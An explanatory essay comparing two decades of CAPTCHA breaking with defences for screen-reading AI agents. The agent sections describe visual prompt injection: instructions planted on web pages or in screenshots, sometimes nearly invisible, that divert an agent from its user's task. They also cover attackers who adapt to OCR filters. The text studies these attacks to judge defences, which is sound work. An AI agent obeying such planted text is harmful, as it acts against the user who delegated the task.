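# What CAPTCHA breaking suggests about securing AI agents through gaps in machine perception

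## Defences that count on machines seeing worse than people

A CAPTCHA is a test, generated and graded by a computer, that people should pass and programs should fail. The best-known kind shows a word in warped letters and asks the visitor to type it. The test depends on a perceptual gap, meaning a difference in what two readers, here a person and a program, can make out in the same image or sound. Some defences for AI agents that read screens and images depend on related gaps. One blurs or shrinks what the agent sees, in the hope that a hostile instruction becomes unreadable. Another turns untrusted text into an image, on the assumption that a model is less likely to follow instructions in an image than in text. CAPTCHAs have publicly tested the first idea, that distorting text can stop a program from reading it, for more than two decades.

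### What a CAPTCHA is

Lecture notes from Rutgers University trace the idea to 1997, when Andrei Broder's team at AltaVista, an early search engine, asked users to retype distorted text. The team wanted to stop spammers from automatically submitting web addresses to raise their rankings. In 2003, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues formalised the idea in *CAPTCHA*, defining a CAPTCHA as a program that generates and grades tests that most humans can pass and current computer programs cannot. One of their motivating examples was a November 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote in it, and MIT won with 21,156 votes to Carnegie Mellon's 21,032, while every other school got fewer than 1,000.

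The word "current" matters in that definition because nobody can prove that no program will ever read warped text. On a mechanistic view, the human brain is itself a program that reads it. Von Ahn and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from cryptography. Cryptographers cannot prove that factoring large numbers is hard, so they assume it, state the assumption precisely, and show that breaking a given system would require factoring better than anyone now can. A CAPTCHA relies on an unsolved AI problem instead of factoring.

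Formally, an AI problem consists of a set of instances (warped images, say), a probability distribution over them, and a function that gives the right answers. A program is a (δ, τ) solution if it answers correctly with probability at least δ within time τ. The problem counts as hard if no current program is such a solution and the AI community agrees that one is hard to find. A test is then an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if two things hold:

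- at least a share α of people pass it with probability greater than β;
- there is a method for turning any program that passes it with probability greater than η into a solution of the hard problem.

The paper's central argument, which follows from the second condition, is that the test creates a "win-win situation". Either nobody breaks it, and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. This is reasonable as an argument about progress in the field, but less comforting to the website's owner, who in the second case loses the protection while everyone else gets the benefit. The paper also acknowledges that "hard" means only that researchers agree a problem is hard, and that many of them expect every hard AI problem to be solved eventually.

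Sites could rely on machines seeing worse than people, even though that gap might not last, for two reasons. First, visitors have to answer within a short time, so a program written next year cannot undo a check that a site ran today, whereas an encrypted document may have to stay secret for years. Second, a site can widen a small gap by repeating the test. If the best program passes one time in ten, requiring two passes in a row cuts its chance to one in a hundred, while a person who passes 95 times in 100 still gets through about 90 times. Programs did learn to read the warped text, and *CAPTCHA Types and Breaking Techniques* (Tariq, Khan and colleagues, 2023) described almost all conventional CAPTCHA systems as compromised.

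### How an agent reads a screen

An agent is a model that acts through tools or a computer interface on a user's behalf. A screen-reading agent runs on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text or actions. Two guides for developers, Anthropic's *Computer use tool* and OpenAI's *Computer use*, describe much the same loop:

1. The user states a task in words.
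2. The model asks for a screenshot, and a program on the developer's side takes one and sends it.
3. The model replies with actions, such as a click at a given pixel position, a string to type or a scroll.
4. The developer's program carries these out on a real or virtual computer and sends back a picture of the changed screen.
5. The model chooses its next actions from the new picture, and the cycle goes on until it asks for no more.

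The model never touches the computer directly. In the purely visual version of this loop, nearly everything it has to go on about the state of the screen comes from the pictures. (Some agents get more. The browser tool in Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* supplies the structure of a web page alongside the screenshot.)

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, write one step of the loop as

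a_t = π(p, h_t, x_t)

where p is the prompt (the standing instructions plus the user's request), h_t is the history of earlier screenshots and actions, x_t is the current screenshot, π is the model and a_t is the action it picks. The user and the developer control p. Whoever made the web page controls much of x_t. The model takes in both and returns a single action.

This makes visual prompt injection possible, in which a third party places instructions in an image or on a screen to divert an agent from its user's task. In an example from Du and colleagues, a user wants the agent to press a shop's "Buy Now" button, but the page also has a line telling the reader to click a link further down. If the attack succeeds, the agent clicks the link. In the notation above, the attacker has replaced x_t with a slightly different screenshot, x_t′, that makes the model do something other than what the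 user asked.

The attacker needs little access or knowledge. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who controls only content that is legitimately theirs, such as their own shop page or an email they send, and who knows neither the user's request nor how the agent works. A person would usually spot the planted line easily, but the user has handed the task to the agent and is not watching.

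Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes follows commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions. Anthropic also runs classifiers on screenshots to flag likely prompt injections. OpenAI tells developers to treat screenshots and all other third-party content as untrusted, and to accept only the user's direct instructions as permission.

### The roles change

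In a CAPTCHA, the defender draws text that an adversary's machine tries to read. Visual prompt injection reverses these roles, so the attacker draws the text and the defender's machine reads it. A website's operator only wants the machine to fail the CAPTCHA, but an agent's owner wants the agent to miss the injected line and still read everything else on the page, including the price, the delivery date and the button label.

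It is hard to make a planted instruction unreadable to an agent without also obscuring the legitimate text around it, because both may have the same size, typeface and colour. CAPTCHA designers can distort letters as much as people will tolerate, but anyone who degrades an agent's screenshots has to stop where the agent's own work begins to suffer. Developer guides instead recommend making screenshots easier to read. OpenAI recommends sending them at full resolution, up to 10.24 million pixels, because this makes clicks more accurate. Anthropic gives Claude a zoom action for text too small to read in an ordinary screenshot.

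A website generates a new random image for every visitor, so what matters for a program that solves CAPTCHAs is its average performance. An attacker who plants text, however, chooses the image. Du and colleagues assume that this attacker can first refine it against publicly available agents, and so can discard the failures and publish the version that worked.

Repetition helps the operator of a CAPTCHA, but here it helps the attacker. Cao and colleagues describe attackers who scatter instructions through pop-ups, social media, messages and emails and wait for an agent to come across them. If each encounter independently has a 1% chance of diverting an agent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred encounters is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

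Despite these differences, the machine that solves CAPTCHAs and the agent that needs protecting are increasingly the same. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) treats agents that can operate a computer as the newest visitors that websites have to keep out in an arms race between CAPTCHAs and AI. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to have the agent check with the user immediately before it solves a CAPTCHA. A model that gets better at reading a website's warped letters has presumably also got better at reading an attacker's faint or crooked ones. This is the main reason to expect the history of CAPTCHA breaking to be relevant to agents at all.

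### Four gaps

People use "a gap between human and machine perception" to mean several different things, and a defence based on one can fail while a defence based on another still works.

A *legibility gap* exists where people can make out text or images that a given machine cannot. The warped word in a CAPTCHA is one example. Another is a sidebar whose file names a person can read easily but Claude may not be able to read in a scaled-down screenshot, which is one of the cases for which Anthropic provides the zoom action. A legibility gap always depends on the machine and its settings, and in the sidebar case one zoom is enough to close it.

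A *detector gap* is a difference between what a protective filter can read and what the agent it protects can read. Many filters begin with optical character recognition (OCR), which converts text in an image into characters. An OCR program might return nothing for a pale line of text on a white page that the agent reads easily. Even if both machines usually read well, an attacker needs only one place where the agent reads better than the filter. To help close this gap, Du and colleagues added a step to their filter that brings out low-contrast text before OCR.

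*Human-invisible text* is text that a model reads but a person looking at the same page does not notice. For example, the browser company Brave reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that Perplexity's AI browser Comet treated nearly invisible text in a screenshot as commands. An ordinary CAPTCHA relies on something that humans can do and machines cannot. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) is named for the opposite case, and it studies characters that reach the model but never show up on a standard display. Human-invisible text defeats a safeguard that people tend to take for granted, that somebody could look at the page and see what is wrong with it.

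A model has a *modality gap* if it is less likely to obey an instruction shown as an image or played as sound than the same instruction given as text. If a typed instruction says to reply HELLO and a picture beside it says to reply GOODBYE, such a model will tend to reply HELLO. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), who give this example in *Render Before Reading*, suspect that training causes the gap, because developers teach models to follow instructions mostly with typed examples and present pictures mostly as things to describe or answer questions about.

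Strictly speaking, the modality gap is not a perceptual gap, since the model may read the picture perfectly well. This makes it easy to confuse with a legibility gap in practice. If a model ignores an instruction in tiny pictured type, it may have failed to read it or declined to follow it, and the output looks the same either way. Zhang and colleagues guard against the confusion by first giving each instruction alone, to check that the model can follow it from a picture. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, render the same prompts at twelve letter sizes from 6 to 28 pixels, and test blur and other damage separately at one fixed size. They express the modality gap as a number, the attack success rate for images minus the attack success rate for text, so that a negative value means text is the stronger channel for the attacker. (An attack success rate is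 the share of test cases in which an attack reaches its stated goal.)

CAPTCHAs are most directly relevant to the legibility gap. They have no real counterpart to the modality gap, because a CAPTCHA depends on whether a program can read the text, not on whether the program follows instructions in it.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed attacker uses attacks that take no account of the defence, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and revises the attack in response. Suppose a developer shrinks every screenshot before the model sees it, then tests this defence on a hundred stored pages with instructions planted in small type. The attacks fail, but an adaptive attacker would write in larger type, so the developer has learned little about the defence beyond how it handles those hundred pages.

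*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets out a strict version of the idea for defences against adversarial perturbations, which are small computed changes to an image that alter a model's output but matter little to a person. In its account, an adaptive attack comes after the defender has completely specified the defence. The attacker exploits knowledge of the defence, limited only by the threat model (the stated assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities). If the defender then patches the defence, the attacker can study the patched version.

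The paper also recommends scoring each test case by whichever attack does best on it. For example, if two attacks each succeed on 20 of 100 cases, with no overlap, either attack alone has a success rate of 20%, but the case-by-case score is 40%.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider an evaluation against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". A defence that fails even against old attacks is useless, but passing such a test proves little. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, an old security rule that one should assume the adversary knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that, for prompt injection, results against a fixed set of attacks can substantially overstate real protection.

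From the start of CAPTCHA theory, von Ahn and colleagues assumed that the adversary knows exactly how the test works, apart from the random numbers used to generate each new instance. They did not count a test as a CAPTCHA if it relied on a secret database or secret code. According to them, AltaVista designed its earlier system only to defeat off-the-shelf OCR, which is effectively a fixed attacker.

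How quickly did perceptual gaps close once people who knew a test's design tried to close them? Which assumptions behind today's agent defences have held up against attackers who know those defences?

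## Distorted text, and how programs learned to read it

EZ-Gimpy, an early CAPTCHA that Yahoo used to protect free email registration, showed one distorted English word on a busy background. Gimpy, a harder test from the same group at Carnegie Mellon University, showed ten words in overlapping pairs, and the visitor had to name three of them. Both tests relied on programs being unable to recognise an object in clutter designed to confuse them, which was true of the OCR programs of the day.

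### Matching whole words

*Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (Mori and Malik, 2003) described a program that broke both tests with a general method for recognising shapes. The program traced the edges in an image, picked some points on them, and recorded the rough distance and direction from each one to the other edge points. This record changes little when a letter bends slightly, so the program could match a bent letter to a clean one.

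One of the two versions tried on EZ-Gimpy looked for single letters first and kept only the strings that spelled a word in the test's 561-word dictionary. It identified the right word in 158 of 191 test images, or 83%. The other version compared whole words at once and got 176 right, or 92%.

The letters in Gimpy were so obscured that a person could hardly have read one in isolation, so Mori and Malik used only whole-word matching there. The first or last two letters of a word were usually visible, which let the program narrow the dictionary to a short list. The program then guessed one word of a pair, deleted the edges that matched it, and looked for the second word in what remained. It identified three words correctly in 33% of its attempts. That figure comes from only 24 images, so the true rate could easily be 20% or 50%, but even 20% would be far too high for a site that a program can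 visit thousands of times.

The small dictionaries helped programs a great deal. Even a blind guess among 561 words is right about once in 561 tries. In 2004, Moy and colleagues raised the success rate on EZ-Gimpy to 99% in *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*. They also identified all four letters in 78% of images from Gimpy-r, a related test.

### One letter at a time

The obvious fix was to replace dictionary words with random strings, so that a program would have to recognize each character without help from a word list. In 2004 two Microsoft researchers, Chellapilla and Simard, tested whether programs could do this on six deployed schemes in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* ("human interactive proof" is another name for a CAPTCHA). They gave their programs no dictionary, even for schemes that used real words.

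Each program worked in two stages. A hand-written routine did the segmentation, which means that it divided the image into separate characters. A neural network then recognised each character. The chance of solving a whole test is therefore

success = s × rⁿ

where s is the share of images that the program segments correctly, r is its accuracy on each character once the segmentation is right, and n is the number of characters. The formula treats errors on different characters as independent. Chellapilla and Simard reported these results:

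| Scheme | s | r | n (average) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, version 2 | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
| Yahoo (EZ-Gimpy) | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.23 | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.89% |

The network read at least 82% of single characters in every scheme, while the success rate for segmentation (separating the characters) ranged from 10% to 95%. Most failures came from segmentation, even though most of the programming effort had gone into it. Google's scheme, the hardest of the six, only warped the letters and set them so close together that they often touched. It had no background clutter.

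Chellapilla and Simard wanted a test that people would pass more than 80% of the time and programs less than once in 10,000 attempts. Making single characters hard to recognize could not achieve this. If a program could segment an eight-character test perfectly, it would have to read no more than about 32% of the characters correctly to stay below one success in 10,000, since 0.32⁸ is roughly 0.0001. People would have to read about 97% of them correctly to pass 80% of the time. No known way of drawing a character came close to producing that difference.

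Later work made the idea look worse. *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, a 2005 paper by Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, reported the result in its title from a series of user studies and computer experiments. In research from this period, a neural network recognised 95% to 100% of single characters under six typical distortions, some of them severe.

Segmentation looked much more promising. A program that does not know where the letters are has to try its recogniser at many positions, and at some of these it will mistake a stray curve or parts of two neighbouring letters for a letter. If it finds 20 candidates for eight real characters, there are 125,970 ways to choose eight of them. A network can learn to recognise a K from examples, but nobody can collect examples of everything that is not a letter. People were surprisingly good at picking out the real characters.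 Chellapilla and Simard therefore advised designers to concentrate on segmentation, and Microsoft deployed a scheme built on this principle for Hotmail registrations.

### Segmentation as a defence

Microsoft's scheme drew eight characters, all capital letters or digits, and scattered arcs among them. Some arcs were as thick as the characters and looked like pieces of them. Thinner arcs ran across the characters and joined them, and others in the background colour cut gaps through them. The designers adjusted the scheme over several years.

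In the summer of 2007, Yan and El Ahmad at Newcastle University attacked a Microsoft CAPTCHA with simple image processing and no machine learning. They studied 100 sample images and found that arcs and letters differed in ways the designers had not randomised (*A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA*, 2008). Letters sat along the middle of the image, while thick arcs lay nearer the edges. None of the arcs enclosed a hole, as letters such as A, B and D do. The thick arcs also never touched a letter, because that would have made the test too hard for people. Every image had exactly eight characters, so the program could look for that many pieces. Where letters ran together, it cut the joined shape into pieces of equal width.

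On 500 new images the program segmented 92% correctly, in about 84 milliseconds each. Yan and El Ahmad did not run the recognition stage. They took 95% per character from the earlier research, which they thought conservative because the letters in their samples were less distorted, and estimated the overall success rate:

0.92 × 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.92 × 0.663 ≈ 0.61

So a program could expect to pass about 61% of the time, against a design target of 0.01%.

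The same calculation shows why small gains in reading single letters mattered. If r rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the chance of getting all eight characters right rises from 66% to 92%, and overall success rises from 61% to 85%. Perfect segmentation with r still at 0.95 would raise overall success only to 66%. The program segments each image once but has to recognise eight characters, so a 5% error rate per character quickly compounds.

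Yan and El Ahmad tried related attacks on two other companies' schemes. Yahoo connected its letters with angled lines, and a variant of the attack segmented 77% of the images, for an estimated success rate of about 60%. Google crowded its letters together, and the attack segmented only 12 of 100 images, for an estimated success rate of 8.7%. All of the attacks relied on small gaps between letters, and closing those gaps would have defeated them entirely. The researchers therefore concluded only that the three companies had done a bad job of making letters hard to segment, not that the principle had failed.

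They also recalled their earlier work on a group of CAPTCHAs that had resisted the best OCR software on the market. The distortion moved each letter's pixels around but usually left their number unchanged, so a program that merely counted pixels identified the letters almost every time. Testing the scheme against good general OCR software had therefore shown very little about how it would hold up against a program written to break it.

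The most systematic test of segmentation was *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, by Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell at Stanford (2011). They collected 11,000 images from each of 15 schemes on popular websites and paid online workers to label them. They then tested a single tool, Decaptcha, on 1,000 unseen images per scheme. It broke 13 of the 15 schemes, where a scheme counted as broken if at least 1% of the tool's answers were correct.

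The results for 14 of the schemes, grouped by their main defence against segmentation, were as follows (for Wikipedia, at 25%, the researchers listed no such defence):

| Defence | Share of Decaptcha's answers that were correct |
|---|---|
| Confusing backgrounds | Captcha.net 73%, NIH 72%, Blizzard 70%, Authorize 66%, Reddit 42%, Skyrock 2% |
| Lines through the text | Slashdot 35%, Digg 20%, CNN 16% |
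| Letters pushed together | Megaupload 93%, eBay 43%, Baidu 5%, Google 0%, reCAPTCHA 0% |

These shares exclude images that the tool skipped. It answered only half of CNN's images, for example, so it solved about 8% of all the CNN images it was given.

CAPTCHAs that pushed characters together produced both the best and the worst result in the table, mostly depending on how much else about the image an attacker could predict. eBay always used six digits of nearly equal width, so Decaptcha could estimate where to separate them without detecting any boundary. Google varied both the number of characters and their size, which left no basis for such an estimate. Slashdot used real words, so adding a spelling check raised Decaptcha's score there from 24% to 35%.

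Bursztein and colleagues recommended pushing letters together, with random text lengths and letter sizes, as the main defence. This was good advice in 2011, but it depended on attackers continuing to separate the letters before recognising them.

### What the distortions cost people

Designers could always have made the text harder to read, but errors on individual letters compound for people just as they do for programs. Someone who reads each letter correctly 99% of the time will pass an eight-letter test about 92% of the time. At 97% per letter, this falls to 78%. A distortion that seems mild on a single letter can therefore make many visitors fail. Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005), in *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, already described an arms race in which the tests were getting harder for genuine users while attackers were getting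 better at breaking them.

Enlarging the character set was probably the defence that added the least security for the difficulty it caused people. In figures that Bursztein and colleagues compared, human accuracy fell from 98% with digits alone to 82% with digits and upper- and lower-case letters. The attacker had to train the classifier on 40 labelled examples instead of 10, and its accuracy fell only from 100% to 92%. People confuse a capital O with a zero, or a lower-case l with a capital I, however many they have seen, because the image often doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

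Of the ways Bursztein and colleagues tried to disguise single letters, warping lowered machine accuracy the most, but two standard classifiers still scored 50% and 61%. An attacker who can retry can succeed with much lower accuracy, whereas a visitor who fails half the time gives up. Warping also reduced human accuracy significantly, so the researchers advised against it.

Background clutter gave little protection because it had to leave the text visible to people. Blizzard, a games company, placed its words on random screenshots from its games, but the letters had to stand out and came in a limited number of colours. Decaptcha kept whatever matched a likely text colour and removed the rest. Skyrock used colours that look different to people but have similar red, green and blue values. Decaptcha got past the 1% mark there by measuring hue instead, which is closer to how people see colour.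 Bursztein and colleagues concluded that designers should use backgrounds only as decoration.

For a time, touching letters were the only distortion that hindered machines much more than people, but human accuracy also dropped sharply once the letters overlapped by more than about five pixels. The schemes that resisted attack were not easy for people either. Earlier estimates, which Bursztein and colleagues called optimistic, put human accuracy at 72% to 75% on reCAPTCHA, compared with 89% to 98% on four of the schemes that their tool broke.

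### Reading without segmenting first

Google itself removed the last assumption while working on house numbers. In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013) wanted to read street addresses from photographs so that Google could place buildings on its maps. Earlier systems found the number, divided it into digits and recognised each digit in separate steps. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one deep neural network to go directly from the pixels to the whole number.

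The network estimates how many characters there are and what each of them is. The probability that it assigns to a particular string s₁…sₙ, given an image X, is

P(s₁…sₙ | X) = P(L = n | X) × P(S₁ = s₁ | X) × … × P(Sₙ = sₙ | X)

where L is the length of the string and Sᵢ is the character in position i. Suppose that the image shows the number 175 and that the network is 90% sure of the length and 90% sure of each digit. Its confidence in the complete answer is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

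This formula closely resembles s × rⁿ, but it has no segmentation term s. The first factor concerns only the number of characters, and the network never has to locate the boundaries between them. Every factor depends on the whole image, so the network can use evidence from the entire word to identify each letter. In the older programs, a bad cut ruined everything that followed, because the recogniser received half of one letter and a bit of the next. Removing the separate segmentation stage removed the point at which touching letters could reliably stop the program.

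The researchers' explanation was that the network's early layers learn to find and separate the characters, so the later layers can focus on recognising them. Their evidence is indirect. Accuracy on house numbers kept rising as they added layers, up to 11, and making shallower networks larger did not produce the same gain.

They then trained a similar network on the hardest category of text from reCAPTCHA, one of the two schemes that had defeated Decaptcha two years earlier. It transcribed 99.8% of 100,000 test words correctly. If we apply the old formula to an eight-letter word and assume perfect segmentation, this rate would require about 99.97% accuracy per character. It is also well above the 72% to 75% estimated for people, although that estimate covered complete reCAPTCHA tests and the network was given one cropped word at a time.

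The best network got only 96% right on a public set of house numbers, which is less accurate than programs were on warped text drawn specifically to defeat them. This is probably because a CAPTCHA generator is a program with a fixed set of fonts and distortions. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on millions of its images, which presumably covered nearly everything it could produce. The public house-number set was much smaller, and photographs vary in ways that nobody designed.

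Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that distorted text alone had become a much less useful test, but pointed out that reCAPTCHA still worked because by then it judged visitors on many signs besides the typed answer. In 2014, Elie Bursztein and a different group of colleagues also built a solver that learned segmentation and recognition together. On the web page for the 2011 paper, Bursztein and colleagues now warn that such generalised techniques have made both its attacks and its design guidelines obsolete.

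### Fewer labelled examples

The network had one practical weakness as an attack: it needed a lot of training data. Google's researchers could obtain millions of reCAPTCHA images with their answers, but an outsider would have had to collect the images from the site and pay people to type in the answers. Older programs needed far fewer images (Decaptcha reached its published scores with 500 training examples per scheme), but someone had to work out by hand how to segment each new design, or at least adjust the tool to it.

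Some researchers kept the older approach and made it more general. In *A Simple Generic Attack on Text Captchas*, Gao, Yan and colleagues (2016) reported success rates of 5% to 77% on a wide range of schemes, including those of Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Amazon. Their attack averaged less than 15 seconds per image on an ordinary desktop computer.

According to WGBH's *AI Model Fundamentally Cracks CAPTCHAs, Scientists Say* (2017), Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, argued that earlier attacks generally exploited weaknesses in one particular kind of CAPTCHA, which its owner could fix with a slight change. The model that George and colleagues describe in *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* (2017) instead infers how letter shapes could have combined to produce the image. It segments and recognises characters in the same process, with no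 rules written for CAPTCHAs. It also beat deep neural networks at reading text in photographs, using about one three-hundredth of the training data. That ratio comes from the photographs, so it does not directly give the saving on CAPTCHAs.

Ye, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Yet Another Text Captcha Solver*, kept the deep network but generated its training data. They started with 500 real images from a target site and trained two networks against each other. One produced imitation CAPTCHAs, and the other was trained to distinguish them from the real ones. Training stopped when the second network could catch fewer than 5% of the imitations. The program set the letters in each imitation, so the right answer was already known and nobody had to label the image.

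The imitator took about two days to make for each scheme and could then produce a million images in less than a minute. Ye and colleagues trained a solver on these images, then refined it on the small set of real ones. They cite earlier work in which a solver of this type needed more than 2.3 million real images.

The researchers tested the method on 33 schemes, 11 of which were used by 32 of the 50 most popular websites in April 2018. It broke all 33 by the usual standard, including some that four earlier solvers had never solved, and took less than 0.05 seconds per image on a desktop graphics processor. In Lancaster University's *New attack could make website security captchas obsolete*, the lead student author, Guixin Ye, said websites should abandon CAPTCHAs.

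The method also weakened the remedy George had described. A site could still add a noisier background or a new font, which might well stop an existing solver. But the attacker could respond with another 500 images and a few days of mostly automatic training, and every redesign risked making the test harder for people.

All the earlier solvers had to be trained or adjusted to read CAPTCHAs. Current vision-language models can read much plain distorted text as part of their general ability to read images, without labelled samples from the site. OpenAI's rule for agents that meet a CAPTCHA would make little sense if the agents could not solve any. An agent may therefore be able to read warped or cluttered text on its screen the first time it sees it, even if no attacker has built a solver.

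## Pictures, sound and computed noise as harder tests

As programs got better at reading warped letters, CAPTCHA designers looked for tasks that would be harder to automate. Recognising an animal in a photograph seemed a good candidate. A letter has only a few standard shapes, but a cat can be almost any colour, in any pose, in front of any background. Many sites already offered spoken tests for people who could not see the visual ones. Some designers later added adversarial perturbations to the images, which is noise computed to make the solving programs fail.

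### Cats and dogs

In *Asirra*, Elson, Douceur and colleagues (2007) proposed a test that asked visitors to pick out the cats from 12 photographs of cats and dogs. The photographs came from Petfinder.com, a pet adoption site with three million images that people had already sorted. In user studies, people passed 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. The designers expected computers to have at best a 1 in 54,000 chance of passing, "barring a major advance in machine vision".

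A program that labels each photograph correctly with probability p passes the whole test with probability p¹². Guessing at random gives 0.5¹², or 1 in 4,096. Computer vision experts had suggested in an informal poll that getting above 60% per photograph would be difficult without a major advance, and 0.6¹² is about 0.2%. (The figure of 1 in 54,000 is lower than the chance for random guessing, so it presumably also counts on Asirra's limits on repeated attempts.)

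A year later, Golle's *Machine learning attacks against the Asirra CAPTCHA* (2008) described a program that classified 82.7% of the photographs correctly. It combined standard classifiers trained on colour and texture, and did not look for ears or noses. Its chance of getting all twelve photographs in a test right was about 10% (0.827¹²), roughly fifty times the designers' estimate for machine vision. Golle advised against Asirra's partial-credit rule, which weakened the test considerably, but thought that a limit on guessing could still make it usable.

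Kaggle, a site that hosts data science contests, later ran a public competition using the Asirra photographs. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (2014), Pierre Sermanet won with 98.9% accuracy. At that accuracy, a program would pass a 12-photograph test about 88% of the time.

People still sorted the photographs more accurately than the winning program, but the gap had become too small to use in a practical test. People's 99.6% pass rate on 12 photographs implies about one mistake in 3,000 photographs, compared with one in 90 for Sermanet's entry. Asirra would have needed more than 400 photographs per test to push that program's pass rate below 1%, and few visitors would sort that many to open an email account.

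Sermanet had recently won a contest for locating objects in ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs used in vision research, and had not set out to break CAPTCHAs. The runner-up apparently used a general image-recognition tool from Berkeley.

### Choosing pictures from a grid

Google launched a new version of reCAPTCHA in December 2014, as Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis (2016) recount in *I'm Not a Human*. Many visitors only had to tick a box while a system scored their risk from other signs. Visitors rated as riskier might see a sample picture and have to choose those with similar content from nine others. If the sample showed a glass of wine, for example, they had to find the other pictures of wine. The test relied on programs struggling to work out what a picture was about.

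By then, several companies were selling that ability. In *I Am Robot* (2016), Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis used image-tagging services, which return words such as "drink" or "cabernet" for a picture, and selected the candidates whose tags best matched the hint. Their program solved 70.78% of 2,235 live reCAPTCHA challenges, in about 19 seconds each. It also solved 83.5% of 200 image challenges from Facebook. Facebook showed 12 candidates instead of nine, but its pictures were available at higher resolution and its wrong answers were unrelated to the right ones, whereas all the pictures in a reCAPTCHA challenge might show food.

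Some of the program's success came from lenient grading and reused pictures. ReCAPTCHA accepted an answer with one wrong picture as long as all the right ones were there, and it reused images across challenges. In a simulation on 700 stored challenges, the best tagging service passed 61.2% under the lenient rule and chose exactly the right pictures in 40.2%. Stricter grading would therefore have lowered the pass rate, but not nearly enough to make the test secure. When Sivakorn and colleagues sent the same 700 challenges to a commercial service that pays people to solve CAPTCHAs, the workers passed only 321, partly because 88 timed out.

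Google changed the system after the researchers disclosed their findings. Later versions asked visitors to find buses, crosswalks or traffic lights, either in a grid of separate photographs or in one photograph cut into squares. Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, describe a 2020 attack by Hossen and colleagues that used a general object detector trained on a standard public photo set, which already included bicycles, buses, cars and traffic lights. The attack solved 83.25% of challenges in about 20 seconds each. *A Low-Cost Attack against the hCaptcha System* (2021) reported over 95% accuracy on a competitor's image test.

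*Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) then reported a 100% success rate and compared it with 68% to 71% in earlier work. The comparison is misleading because the figures measure different things. The 70.78% from Sivakorn and colleagues is the share of individual challenges solved. Plesner and colleagues counted whether their program eventually got through, even if reCAPTCHA made it solve several challenges first. In the most favourable setting, it needed a median of two challenges and never more than eight. It also skipped some challenges because one of its models recognised only nine of the 13 kinds of object.

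Live tests by Salman and Bicakci show how large this effect is. Their own solver got 181 of 206 puzzles (87.9%) right on the first attempt and got through all 100 visits.

Comparing the program with a person is probably more informative than the 100% figure. Under the same conditions, the program and a human volunteer both needed a median of two challenges. The volunteer averaged 3.5 and the program 2.7, a difference that Plesner and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. One volunteer is weak evidence about people in general, but the comparison gives no sign that the pictures were holding the program back.

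Plesner and colleagues first had to train the program's main classifier on about 14,000 labelled images, most of them from a public dataset. According to *Robot Visions* (2026), all the specialised solvers of these years needed some training of this sort. Each could recognise only the objects it had been trained on, so a site could in principle switch to a new object, such as tractors, and the solver would fail until someone retrained it.

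### Spoken digits

Blind visitors cannot solve a test made of pictures, so many sites offer a spoken alternative. Typically, voices say letters or digits at irregular intervals over background noise, and the visitor types what they hear. Designers hoped the noise would confuse programs more than people.

Adding noise to audio CAPTCHAs did not work well even in the early versions. *Breaking Audio CAPTCHAs* (Tam et al., 2008) tried three standard machine-learning methods on tests from popular websites and solved up to 71% of them. A later solver, described in *The failure of noise based non continuous audio captchas*, passed 49% of Microsoft's tests and 45% of Yahoo's. It needed 300 labelled recordings and about 20 minutes of training for the hardest schemes. It often did better than people, so the noise hindered listeners at least as much as programs.

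Both attacks required training a recogniser on the test's own recordings. *unCaptcha* (Bock, Patel and colleagues, 2017) skipped that step by passing reCAPTCHA's spoken digits to free online speech-to-text services, then matching the returned words to digits with similar sounds. The Register's *Say what?* (2017) reports 85.15% accuracy on 450 live challenges, in 5.42 seconds each, which was often less than the recording's playing time. The Next Web's *Researchers built an AI that uses Google's own tools to crack reCAPTCHA* (2017) pointed out that the attack used Google's own tools against Google's test.

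Google responded by improving its detection of automated browsers and replacing the digits with spoken phrases. This stopped the original attack for a while. By June 2018, however, the Maryland researchers had a new version working. It was simpler than the old one and, according to The Register's *Google-whisperers beat reCaptcha voice challenge with 90% success rate* (2019), did better. Companies build speech recognisers mainly for ordinary speech, so switching from isolated digits in noise to phrases probably made the test easier for software to solve.

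Removing the audio test would shut out blind visitors, and adding more noise would make many of them fail. But an attacker can choose the easier test, so a strong picture test protects little if the audio test is weak. According to Plesner and colleagues, Google limits how many audio challenges one user can solve. This restricts the size of an attack but doesn't make the recordings harder to understand.

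### Why the new tasks gave way

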